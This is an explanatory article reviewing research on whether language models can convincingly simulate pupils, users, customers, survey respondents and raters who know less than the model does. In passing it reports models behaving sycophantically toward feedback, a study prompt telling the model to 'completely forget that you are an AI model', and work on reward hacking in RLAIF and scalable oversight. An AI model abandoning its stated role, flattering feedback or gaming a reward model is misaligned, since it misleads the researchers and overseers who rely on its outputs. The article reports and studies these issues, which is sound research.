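*PS²* adjusts ability while the model is writing, which is called guided decoding. It pairs a deliberately weak student model with a strong one. At each step, both models score every possible next word, and the program blends their scores before choosing a word. A single number sets how much weight each model gets, and therefore the simulated pupil's ability. Allie sets its playing strength in much the same way, by mixing a weak player with a strong one. But this blending only varies overall ability, while two real pupils with the same score may have different gaps in their knowledge, as Zhou and colleagues' profiles allow.

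Researchers who have real pupils' answers can train a language model on them. *SMART* (2025) starts from item response theory, a statistical model that gives a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly from the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. The language model writes several answers for a pupil of a stated ability and is trained to prefer those that are more likely for that pupil under the statistical model. A second language model then marks the simulated pupils' answers to new questions, and the marks are used to estimate each question's difficulty. On 49 reading questions and 50 programming questions, this method predicted difficulty better than earlier ones. According to Zhou and colleagues, merely giving a model the pupil's ability as a number had almost no effect. Agreement between the stated ability and the answers was 0.02 to 0.04 with a prompt alone and 0.73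 to 0.77 after training.

Zhou and colleagues describe a "Student Data Paradox", in which a model trained on pupils' errors gets better at reproducing misconceptions but worse at reasoning in general. Unlearning, in which developers train a model to lose a particular skill, could have the same side effect. A child who cannot borrow when subtracting can still read the question, so a good simulation of that child would have to lose the first ability and keep the second.

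### Do weaker models find the same questions hard?

A simpler idea is to use a model that can't answer the questions itself. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated classrooms of pupils answering maths problems. The prompt gave each pupil a grade and a skill level, and told the model to "completely forget that you are an AI model". Gemma models, which are relatively weak at maths, predicted the real difficulty of the problems better than the stronger Llama and Qwen models. Zhou and colleagues report correlations of 0.75 to 0.82 between the study's predicted order of difficulty and the real one when the simulated classes had the same mix of skill levels as the population.

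The smaller models also did slightly better in Balog and Bakken's test. With only a persona prompt, GPT-4o-mini's correlation with real difficulty was 0.32, compared with 0.26 for GPT-5.4. That is still below guessing, and a lower score does not by itself mean more childlike errors.

In Zhou and colleagues' results, Qwen 3.5 122B's overall pass rate on the fractions test was only three points higher than the real pupils' when it had its reasoning mode off and no list of skills. But its pass rates on individual questions were typically off by 37 points. The simulated pupils also varied little, so the model probably got some questions right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, where a class of children would be divided.

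Weaker models also seem to make errors more because they are language models than because they are weak. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses* (2025) compared the probability that a model gives each answer option with the share of people who chose it. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary, the 18 open-weight models resembled one another more than they resembled people. The larger models were too confident in a single answer. Raising the temperature made their answers more human-like, but the correlations with people remained modest and were strongest for reading questions.

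Averaging several models' estimates of question difficulty helps up to a point, because it removes errors peculiar to one model but keeps those the models share. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) used questions from the American medical licensing exam, the Cambridge English test and the reading and maths parts of the SAT, a college admissions test. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the rank correlation between models' estimates and real difficulty was below 0.50 on average. GPT-5 reached 0.34 and the older GPT-4.1 reached 0.44, while a combination of 14 models reached 0.66. *One LLM Does Not Simulate All Students* (Que, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses different models to simulate pupils of different ability.

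A test designer wants to know which questions separate strong pupils from weak ones, as well as how the questions rank by difficulty. If three quarters of a class gets a question right, the quarter that misses it might be the weakest readers or a random mixture. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) reports that language models have trouble judging how well reading questions separate pupils. This is harder than ranking questions by difficulty because the simulator has to get both the pupils' average and the differences between them right.

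The newest models in the two most detailed studies were GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.7-Flash in the reading test and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the fractions test. Neither study included GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, which played ignorant characters very well in Zhang's scenes. Newer models might do better, since Claude Sonnet 5 made lifelike errors on trick puzzles. But the tempting answers to such puzzles are famous, while a model given a new reading question has to work out for itself what a ten-year-old would get wrong.

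## Can a language model stay ignorant through a conversation?

A conversation gives a model many more chances than a single test question to reveal something that a simulated beginner should not know, because the other speaker can rephrase the question, offer a hint, ask for a reason or say that the answer is wrong. Real learners sometimes give up a false belief once someone explains what is wrong with it, so a faithful simulator also has to keep an error through some remarks and drop it after others.

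### Pupils who know too much

In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska examine simulated pupils that teachers use for practice. One of them, a third-grader called Raphael, calculates 325 − 74 as 351 because he takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column, which gives 7 − 2 = 5 in the tens place. The model playing him receives a profile in which he knows subtractions up to 20 by heart but cannot borrow. He doesn't learn to borrow during the conversation, because the exercise trains teachers to find out how a pupil thinks.

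In one exchange, a teacher asked Raphael how many apples he would have if someone took 30 from 325. His method gives 315, but the model gave the correct answer, 295. This is competence leakage, which the study separates into two forms. A simulated pupil can show too much knowledge of the subject, as here, or of his own mistakes, as when Raphael explained that his mistake was always subtracting the smaller digit.

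Xu and colleagues used 130 transcripts of human teachers talking to three such pupils, containing 3,339 pupil utterances. Human annotators marked 488 of these, about 15%, as violating the profile. The researchers selected only transcripts with at least one violation, so this is not the rate a teacher would normally see. The last two columns of the table give shares of the violations.

| Simulated pupil | Utterances | Violations | Knew too much about the subject | Knew too much about own mistakes |
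|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 1, adding | 958 | 181 | 36.5% | 7.7% |
| Grade 3, subtracting (Raphael) | 1,768 | 251 | 66.9% | 12.4% |
| Grade 5, identifying a powder (Caleb) | 613 | 56 | 55.4% | 10.7% |

Some of the other violations showed too little competence. When asked to take 70 from 120, Raphael once said he didn't know, although his method gives 150. The study describes excess competence as the main problem in all three scenarios, but it accounts for at most 44% of violations in the first-grade one.

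To find out when leaks recur, Xu and colleagues took questions that had made Raphael or Caleb leak and put them to five model configurations, with and without the conversation that had led up to them. GPT-5.3-chat, which had originally played both pupils, violated the profile again at these rates:

| What came before the question | Raphael | Caleb |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the profile | 61.7% | 21.6% |
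| The original conversation, pasted into the instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| The original conversation, replayed turn by turn | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| The same teacher's questions, with new answers from the model | 70.0% | 33.3% |

The leak came back more often when a conversation came before the question. The two middle rows probably exaggerate this effect, since GPT-5.3-chat had already leaked once in the same context. In the last row, where the model started the conversation afresh, the increase over the isolated question was only 8 points for Raphael and 12 for Caleb. These differences are only suggestive, because language models judged the replies and the researchers agreed with 81% of the roughly 200 clearer verdicts they checked. However, most of the other models showed the same pattern.

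More capable models generally leaked less, but longer reasoning did not consistently reduce leakage. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 leaked slightly less on isolated questions but slightly more in conversations.

### Learning from the wrong correction

Raphael's profile forbids him to learn, but a simulated pupil that can learn should do so because of what the teacher says. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) tested whether this happens. They gave seven models a maths problem and a wrong answer produced by a known misconception, and told each model that it was a student who believed the answer. The teacher then gave one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer, misaligned feedback addressed a different one, and generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong.

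If F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of replies that switch to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, the *selective flip score* is

SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G).

A pupil who corrects himself 80% of the time after targeted feedback, 20% after misaligned feedback and 10% after generic feedback scores 0.65, while one who corrects himself equally often after all three scores zero. The table gives results for five of the models on problems with well-known error patterns.

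| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Selective flip score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 80B with reasoning | 96% | 95% | 95% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

No model scored above 0.14 on either set of problems, even when prompted to consider whether the feedback matched its own approach. Models that were better at finding the right answer after generic feedback tended to score lower.

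In one example, the simulated student had answered 13 to |x + 1| = −14, an equation with no solution. The teacher gave misaligned feedback, warning against splitting the expression inside the bars. Qwen3 80B, playing the student, replied that it had forgotten that an absolute value can never be negative, which the teacher hadn't mentioned. The model had apparently treated the correction as a cue to solve the problem again with its own knowledge.

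The prompt gave each model the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it. Several misconceptions can lead to the same answer, so the prompt may not have made clear which one to defend. Do and colleagues partly addressed this by having models explain their answer before the teacher replied. The stronger models' explanations often fitted the intended misconception, but these models then abandoned it as readily as before.

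The study also did not compare the simulated pupils with real ones. A real pupil told to try again might notice a slip, and might not understand targeted feedback that is only one sentence long. The 96% success rate after targeted feedback is therefore probably unrealistic too, and a simulator with a perfect selective flip score would not be behaving like a real pupil. *StudentSim*, which trains simulators on individual learners' records, also scores how the simulators respond to guidance. It does not establish how closely a simulator's response matches that of the student it models. Testing this would require controlled studies that give real students the same guidance.

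Training improved selectivity. Do and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write replies in which a pupil corrects himself after targeted feedback and otherwise defends his answer, keeps it or gets confused. Training on these replies raised Qwen3 4B's score by 0.555 on the first set of problems and by 0.250 on the second, where the distinctions between misconceptions are finer. Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.447 and 0.090.

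They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and receives a reward for each. After targeted feedback, a correct answer earned 1 point and any other reply lost 1. After misaligned or generic feedback, a correct answer lost half a point and any other reply earned half. If the three kinds of feedback are equally common, the average reward is

⅓(2F_T − 1) + ⅓(½ − F_M) + ⅓(½ − F_G) = ⅔ · SFS,

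so a model that maximises its reward also maximises the score. This generally raised scores further, and much of the improvement carried over to the set of problems that a model had not trained on.

### Writing down what the learner knows

The two studies' findings on capability seem to conflict. More capable models leaked less when playing Raphael and Caleb, but models that were better at solving problems were less selective about feedback. The instructions may explain the difference. Raphael's profile describes his method and its limits in detail, and more capable models are better at following a detailed profile. The models in the feedback study were given only a wrong answer and had to rely on their own ability for the rest.

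Yuan and colleagues argue that the competence paradox makes such a specification necessary. Because a model can't remove an expert's methods from its reasoning, its designers have to state what the learner knows, where the errors come from and how both change. A valid simulator, they argue, should apply a misconception wherever it is relevant, make only mistakes that follow from the stated gaps, and otherwise perform at the learner's level. Raphael, for example, should answer 436 − 52 with 424, even if the teacher turns the problem into a story about marbles.

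They also propose that every simulator carry a label from E0 to E4:

| Level | What the designers specify |
|---|---|
| E0 | Nothing about the learner's knowledge |
| E1 | A fixed set of skills or errors |
| E2 | Skills or errors that change with an outside signal, such as the position in a curriculum |
| E3 | Stable misconceptions that cause the learner's errors |
| E4 | Knowledge, and changes in it, estimated from real learners' records |

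The prompts in the feedback study were close to E0. Raphael's profile reads like E3, but the model still leaked, so a prompt can describe the limits of a pupil's knowledge without fully enforcing them. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend pairing the language model with a separate record of what the learner knows and a rule for updating it. Researchers could then tell whether an unrealistic reply came from the record, the rule or the language model. They report no test of this, and warn that real models' knowledge boundaries may fluctuate more than the five levels imply.

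A model's hidden expertise is sometimes useful. In learning by teaching, a human pupil learns a subject by explaining it to a simulated novice. Yuan and colleagues point out that the model playing the novice can use its knowledge to steer the pupil away from mistakes, which a truly ignorant simulator could not do.

### Users who answer their own questions

Developers also simulate the people who use AI assistants, usually by telling an assistant model to play the user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a model stays in its role. The simulated user opened with a common-sense question and a list of possible answers. The assistant said it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. When GPT-4o played the user, it then tried to answer its own question 61% of the time, compared with 20% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. A real person might also guess,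 and the study did not measure how often, but someone who asks because they don't know would not usually supply the answer.

GPT-4o was also worse than GPT-4o-mini at sticking to what the user wanted and at ending the conversation at the right point. Partly on this evidence, Naous and colleagues concluded that better assistants make worse simulators of users. Post-training teaches a model to be helpful, thorough and agreeable, whereas users leave things out and insist on getting what they want.

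Their alternative, UserLM-8b, learned to write the user's side of 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT. Training started from a base model, which led to better predictions of users' messages than starting from a post-trained one. The model saw a short summary of what each user wanted, without the details, because early experiments showed that a simulator given all the details repeats them. In the role test, it tried to answer its own question only 6% of the time.

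An assistant's score depended heavily on which model simulated the user. On 65 maths and programming tasks, a GPT-4o assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but no people attempted these tasks. UserLM-8b also passed on about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, so the assistant may sometimes have failed because the simulated user left out something a real user would have said.

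### Simulated customers against real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulators with people directly. It uses τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an AI agent changes flights or handles returns. Each customer has an instruction card with a goal and some personal details. The researchers had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

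The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the real ones. 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% contained polite phrases, compared with 15.3%. Models also tended to give all their details at once and complain less when things went wrong. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode", because an agent that never has to ask for a missing order number looks better than it is.

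They combined six comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. Four cover behaviour, one compares the agent's success rates, and one compares customers' ratings of the agent. For each behaviour, with M the model's rate and H the human rate, the score is

100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o's rate of short messages therefore scores about 7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall, while comparing separate groups of people with one another gave a score of 92.7.

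UserLM-8b scored 62.0, below nearly all the general-purpose models in the main comparison. It gave almost twice as many identifying details per message as people did and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8b and the three other models trained for simulation than with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to poor instruction following rather than realism. Their explanation weakens the case for treating the 57.4% in the earlier study as the more realistic figure. The card may also have been an unfair test, since UserLM-8b was trained on short summaries but here received every detail at once.

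The τ-bench index can miss simulated users who know too much. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users who were working with an agent on apps, games and other projects. One fault, the "co-debugger", made users diagnose technical problems and suggest fixes that the real user would have left to the agent. The behavioural part of the index detected none of the ten faults in these sessions. Three other sets of measures detected five or six, and some of their combined scores favoured users who accepted broken work. The study's own measures detected all ten, but the researchers had designed them in response to these gaps. One of these measures is the share of a conversation's information that comes from the user, which is a direct way to detect a user who knows too much.

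Simulated and real customers also fail for different reasons. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 of the τ-bench shopping tasks with a GPT-4o agent. In a sample of failed conversations, the user alone was at fault in 62.2% of those with real users and 40.0% of those with simulated users. People were given the same information as the models, but they misunderstood their instruction card or followed only part of it. A simulator that uses everything in its instructions won't reproduce these errors.

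Simulation overestimated the agent's success rate on moderate tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. With American participants, the agent succeeded on 39.0% of the moderate tasks, compared with 60% in simulation. On the hardest tasks, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants and never in simulation. Chance probably contributed to the gap on the hardest tasks, because Seshadri and colleagues classed a task as hardest when all five simulated attempts had failed. Even with a true success rate of 20%, all five attempts would fail about a third of the time.

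The simulation was also less accurate for some groups than for others. The typical gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

These gaps matter more when simulated users are also used to train an assistant. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trains assistants by reinforcement learning on conversations with simulated users and tests the assistants with people. It argues that the choice of simulator affects the assistant that people eventually get.

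### Is post-training to blame?

Kang and colleagues argue that post-training replaces many human voices with one assistant's, and that researchers have mistaken this for a fault of language models in general. Given a few lines by one speaker, a base model will continue in a similar voice, whereas a post-trained model tends to treat every remark as an instruction.

To test this, they measured the probability each model assigned to what people wrote next, and compared it with the probability the model assigned to its own text. If a model has learned how people write, the two should be about equal. They were close for base models, but post-trained models assigned much lower probability to people's messages than to their own. Another measure, MAUVE, is near 1 when two collections contain the same kinds of text in the same proportions. Base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three collections of online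 conversations, and post-trained models scored substantially lower.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) extends the finding from writing style to decisions. It uses people's responses in a large collection of psychology experiments, including economic games and reasoning tasks. In three model families, the post-trained versions were consistently worse than their base versions at predicting people's choices.

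Base models sometimes drift off the subject or lose track of what the speaker wanted. Kang and colleagues therefore propose a *tandem model*, in which a base model writes several possible replies to provide variety. A post-trained model then chooses one, without changing it, to keep the conversation on course.

They tried this on conversations between people about bookings and travel, and labelled each turn by its purpose, such as giving information or making a request. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare how often each sequence of three labels occurred in the real and simulated conversations. The tandem came closest to people, at 0.280, compared with 0.325 to 0.331 for the three larger base models and 0.321 to 0.389 for their post-trained versions. In one of the three pairs, the post-trained version was slightly closer than its base model.

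None of these measures tests what a simulated person knows. A reply can have the length, tone and purpose of a real one and still contain a fact the speaker never learned. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge suited to a person's age and education is among the hardest things to reproduce. They also acknowledge that even base models struggle to "unknow" things and too rarely make typical human errors.

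A tandem model could make up for some of that. If a base model makes a certain mistake in 5% of its replies, the chance that at least one of eight replies contains it is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. But the post-trained model then has to choose the mistaken reply about as often as the real person would make the mistake. If it chooses the most sensible reply instead, it may remove the few human errors the base model produced.

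The evidence also suggests that post-training is harmful mainly because of what it teaches. The models that became selective about feedback were post-trained, and more training with a different goal improved them. Post-trained models may also be better at some parts of simulating a less knowledgeable person. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) distinguishes answering as a person would from estimating how people would answer. It cites earlier work in which models described the spread of opinions more accurately than they reproduced it in their own answers. Deciding which facts a ten-year-old probably knows is also a matter of estimation.

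The planned version of the tandem model, in which a supervisor decides whether the simulated person may use a given fact, depends on such estimates. It also sets the kind of explicit limit on information that Yuan and colleagues ask for, so the two sides disagree more about the cause than about the remedy. Changing the kind of model makes a simulated person sound and behave more like a real one, but so far only explicit limits have reliably kept a fact out of the conversation. For example, software hid unheard speech from the models playing Zhang's characters. Such limits are much harder to apply to knowledge stored in the model itself. None of these studies tested the dispute directly by giving matched base and post-trained models the same misconceptions and the same three kinds of feedback.

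## Can simulated survey respondents be as uninformed as real ones?

Researchers usually simulate a survey respondent by giving a language model a short profile and a question, then treating the reply as if a person with that profile had given it. The profiles in *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024), for example, included race, gender, age, party, ideology, interest in politics and church attendance. The replies for hundreds of profiles form a *silicon sample*.

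The idea comes from Argyle and colleagues (2023). According to *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), they took 12 questions from a 2016 survey of American voters and had GPT-3 predict each person's answer to one question from that person's answers to the others. For some questions, the predictions were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers the model gave a 70% chance were correct about 70% of the time.

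Most later work also concerns opinions, where no answer is correct and a model's extra knowledge doesn't obviously make the simulation less accurate. But surveys measure knowledge too, and many real respondents get those questions wrong or don't know the answer. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) reports that fewer than a third of American adults correctly answer basic questions about compound interest, inflation and spreading risk.

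Models sometimes treat opinions as facts. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5 gave the same or almost the same answer every time to several nuanced social-science questions. The researchers called this a "correct answer" effect.

### The hyper-accuracy distortion

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) tested the general knowledge of 1,500 simulated people who differed only in surname and title (Mr, Ms or Mx). They asked each one ten questions with numerical answers. Five of the questions came from an earlier experiment with 52 real people. The prompt said that the person could not look anything up and should guess if unsure.

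The table gives the median answers to those five questions. The numbers in brackets are the widths of the ranges containing the middle half of the answers. Davinci was the largest version of GPT-3 that had not been trained to follow instructions.

| Question | Correct answer | People | Davinci | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) |
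| 100°C in Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) |
| Earth days in a year on Mars | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) |
| Speed of sound in air, metres per second | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 340 (0) |

On each of the ten questions, at least half of GPT-4's simulated people gave the same answer. Their typical answers were exactly right except for the speeds of sound and light, which they rounded. Aher and colleagues called this the *hyper-accuracy distortion*. It also affected ChatGPT and its predecessor, text-davinci-003.

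In the paper's other three experiments, larger models imitated people better. For example, in a simulation of Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, 75 of 100 simulated participants kept giving electric shocks to the end, compared with 26 (65%) of Milgram's 40. Greater capability apparently helped models imitate people's behavior but not their lack of knowledge.

Aher and colleagues suspected that post-training caused the distortion, because it grew across successive versions of GPT-3, but OpenAI had not published enough detail to confirm this. Davinci's answers were more scattered, but some of its errors were probably its own rather than imitations of human ones. Its typical answer for 100°C in Fahrenheit was 100, while people's was 200.

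### Digital twins of real people

People's surnames are almost no guide to what they know, so a fuller profile might produce a more realistic respondent. A *digital twin* simulates one real person from a long record of their answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions, including 85 that tested cognitive abilities. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and asked their twins the same questions.

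Across 164 outcomes, the twins' answers correlated with the real people's at 0.20 on average, compared with 0.15 for simulations that had only demographic details. On a measure of closeness where 1 is a perfect match and random answers score 0.63, the twins scored 0.748 and the demographic simulations 0.746. Hundreds of extra answers therefore made the model slightly better at ranking people but barely better at predicting each person's answers.

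When questions had factual answers, as in a study of fees and surcharges, the twins tended to display perfect knowledge. They also had more quantitative intuition than the people they simulated. Peng and colleagues call this hyper-rationality and compare it to the curse of knowledge. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. This is a problem for researchers measuring what the public doesn't know, since they will often be most interested in less educated people.

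The twins' answers also reflect the psychology literature. In one of the studies, people rated how likely they were to share entertaining headlines, such as a true one about Spotify playlists for dogs left home alone. Earlier research on political news had found that prompting people to think about accuracy makes them favour true stories. With these headlines, the prompt had no measurable effect on people, but it raised the twins' preference for true headlines by 0.61 points on a six-point scale, in line with the earlier research. The twins also showed a strong preference for default options in a well-known experiment but not in a newly designed one, so a twin that reproduces a well-known bias may just be drawing on published accounts of the experiment.

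In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested several other models on people from the same panel. They looked for 16 effects, mostly reasoning biases, that the real participants had shown. Five of the six models reproduced five to seven of these effects, and DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11.

One of these biases is anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it. When asked how many African countries there are, Qwen 2.5 Max's twins gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. They knew the answer and didn't need to estimate it, so the arbitrary number had no estimate to influence.

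Another task was to guess the outcomes of a repeated random event. If a card is red 70% of the time, always guessing red is right 70% of the time. Many people instead guess red on about 70% of turns, which is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. In Zhang and Ma's task, 30% of people chose the better strategy, compared with all of the models.

Uninformed people also skip questions or say that they don't know, but researchers' software often prevents simulated respondents from doing so. Aher and colleagues accepted only whole numbers as answers. Peng and colleagues' program repeated any request that returned a missing answer, so a simulated respondent could say "don't know" only if the survey listed it as an option. Such rules keep the data tidy but can discard the most realistic reply. When Zhang and Ma asked models which words a given word brought to mind, the models left markedly fewer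 answers blank than people did.

### Acting as a respondent or estimating a group's answers

A researcher who wants to know how many people know a fact can have a model answer as one respondent at a time or have it predict what share of the group would answer correctly. *Emulate or Estimate?* calls the first method *emulation* and the second *estimation*.

Suppose 40% of adults know which party controls the Senate, and a model plays 100 of them. If the model's knowledge leaks into every reply, all 100 answer correctly and the result is 60 points too high. This error can't be detected from the simulated data. The usual formula gives the simulated survey a standard error of zero, whereas a survey of 100 real people would have one of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about five points. Simulating 10,000 people would still produce 100%. If the same model is asked directly what percentage of adults know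 the answer and says about 40%, that single reply is more accurate than the whole simulated survey. Even an estimate of 55% would be only 15 points off.

Suppressing the model's knowledge would not be enough to fix the sample. Most adults don't know the answer, so if the model plays each respondent as typical, all 100 get it wrong and the result is 0%. To reach 40%, it has to play 40 respondents who know the answer and 60 who don't, in separate runs that share no information. The chess programs that always play the most likely move have the same problem.

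Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, had models play up to 500 people in surveys that asked respondents to tick everything that applied. With two of the five models, none of the simulated Americans had visited an emergency room, compared with 22.1% of real ones. No model produced a respondent who had recently married, had a child or been a victim of crime. Each of these experiences is unlikely for any one person, so a model that plays everyone as typical leaves them all out.

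Asking the models directly for the population's percentages gave an average error of 6.27 points, compared with 12.39 for the simulated panels, and was more accurate in all nine comparisons. The panels' average error fell to 5.34 points when each simulated person gave a probability for every option instead of ticking boxes. But a reported 22% chance of having been to an emergency room is partly an estimate rather than one person's answer.

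*Emulate or Estimate?* compares three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions about economics from a 2019 survey of Americans. Each model emulated respondents by answering every question 100 times in its own words, for the public as a whole and for six groups, such as Democrats or Protestants. Another model matched the replies to the survey's four options. The models estimated the results by stating what percentage of people would choose each option. The table shows the average error, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the prediction to match the real survey. In the Senate example, the simulated sample's error would be 0.60.

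| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Base models were much better at emulation. Post-trained models were better at estimation in two of the three pairs, and Claude Opus 4.6, which has no public base version to compare, had the lowest error of all, at 0.142. Assuming that all four options are equally popular gives an error of 0.271, and even the base models' emulation was barely better than that. Emulation by base models beat this baseline more clearly on a second measure, which penalises near misses less than distant ones.

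The post-trained models also exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of it.

A post-trained model may be better at estimating how people would answer a survey than at emulating individual respondents, because an estimate is a factual claim and developers train assistants to get facts right. Knowing the correct answer to a survey question does little harm when estimating, since the model can still report how many people don't know it. To emulate respondents, the model has to keep its knowledge out of individual replies and also vary those replies in the right proportions.

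Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, found this split within individual models. They had three models answer as a typical member of a national group and also estimate what percentage of the group would choose each answer. On 37% of questions, the answer a model was most likely to give as a group member was not the one to which it assigned the highest percentage. The estimated percentages matched real opinion better overall, but only because they were more spread out. Both methods were about equally good at picking the group's most popular answer.

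Spreading the percentages out can also make a model look better informed than it is. When one model stated percentages without being told which country to represent, its percentages matched Mongolia's answers better than those of 64 of the 66 countries and regions tested, even though it had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were almost evenly divided among the options, so percentages close to an even split matched them well.

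These comparisons are about opinions and experiences, and their results may not carry over to knowledge. *Emulate or Estimate?* dropped refusals to answer from the human data. The closest evidence on knowledge comes from work on exam questions, where models' estimates of difficulty matched real difficulty only loosely. Direct estimates can also suffer from the curse of knowledge, as the students' estimates did in the study by Camerer and colleagues.

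Models may also have been trained on the published results. Doudkin tried three narrow demographic groups with no published figures, and neither the panels nor the direct question did better than repeating the national percentages.

Estimated percentages also don't show which people know which facts. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) points out that researchers must add a rule for drawing people from these percentages to get a set of simulated respondents. If 40% of people know each of two political facts, anywhere from none to 40% might know both. Drawing each answer independently would give 16%, but the real share is probably higher because people who follow politics tend to know several political facts.

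### Uses that need less accuracy

Some uses of silicon samples require only a rough picture of opinion. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante and Verelst, 2025) compared simulated answers with a Chilean survey and found accuracy above 0.90 on questions about trust, though results varied widely between questions. Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* suggests uses such as testing assumptions, running pilot studies and working out how many people a real study will need.

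Simulated respondents seem reasonable to use in a pilot study, because a confusing question or a broken instruction may show up even if they are too clever. Using their answers to choose a sample size is riskier. The number of people needed grows with the square of the spread of their answers, and in Peng and colleagues' data the simulated twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. If the simulated spread is 70% of the real one, the planned sample will be about half as large as it should be.

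Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' average answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the real average, roughly the error to expect from asking ten people. That may be accurate enough for choosing which of several ideas to test properly. Peng and colleagues suggest that twins may be more useful as well-informed advisers than as copies of people.

Testing theories about how groups behave can require even less realism. Wu and colleagues point to Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which simple, uniform preferences about neighbours are enough to segregate a city. Language models playing the residents reproduced this pattern even though they behaved much alike.

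Researchers can also correct a simulation if they know how wrong it was on an earlier survey. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) uses a survey in which Americans rated social and political groups from 0 to 100. When the researchers treated GPT-3.5's simulated ratings as real data, the resulting margins of error contained the true average in only 3% of cases. They correct for this by measuring the simulation's errors on an earlier wave of the survey, where the real answers are available, and allowing for similar errors in the new one.

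Subtracting the error measured in an earlier survey works less well for knowledge questions if every simulated respondent knows everything. Suppose simulated respondents score 100% on every question in the earlier survey, while real people average 45%. Subtracting the 55-point difference then predicts 45% for every new question, easy or hard. A researcher could make the same prediction from the earlier survey alone.

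## Can simulated raters stand in for the people who judge AI output?

AI developers ask people which of two answers from a model is better. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices. Developers then train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. They also count how often people prefer a new model's answers to a rival's. Researchers need raters too, to find out whether people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people working with an unreliable chatbot did substantially better on difficult tasks than either the people or the chatbot alone.

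Human raters are slow and expensive. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers $3,000 to compare pairs of answers to 10,000 instructions, and $242 for each model evaluation. Simulated ratings cost $6 per thousand, a fiftieth of the price of human ratings.

### An accurate judge or a faithful rater

A model that replaces a human rater can be used either to reach the right verdicts or to reach the verdicts a person would, including the wrong ones. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the instructions for a model that marks mathematical solutions include "Ignore persuasive language". That helps a model judge accurately, but a simulated rater that followed it could not show whether persuasive language works on people.

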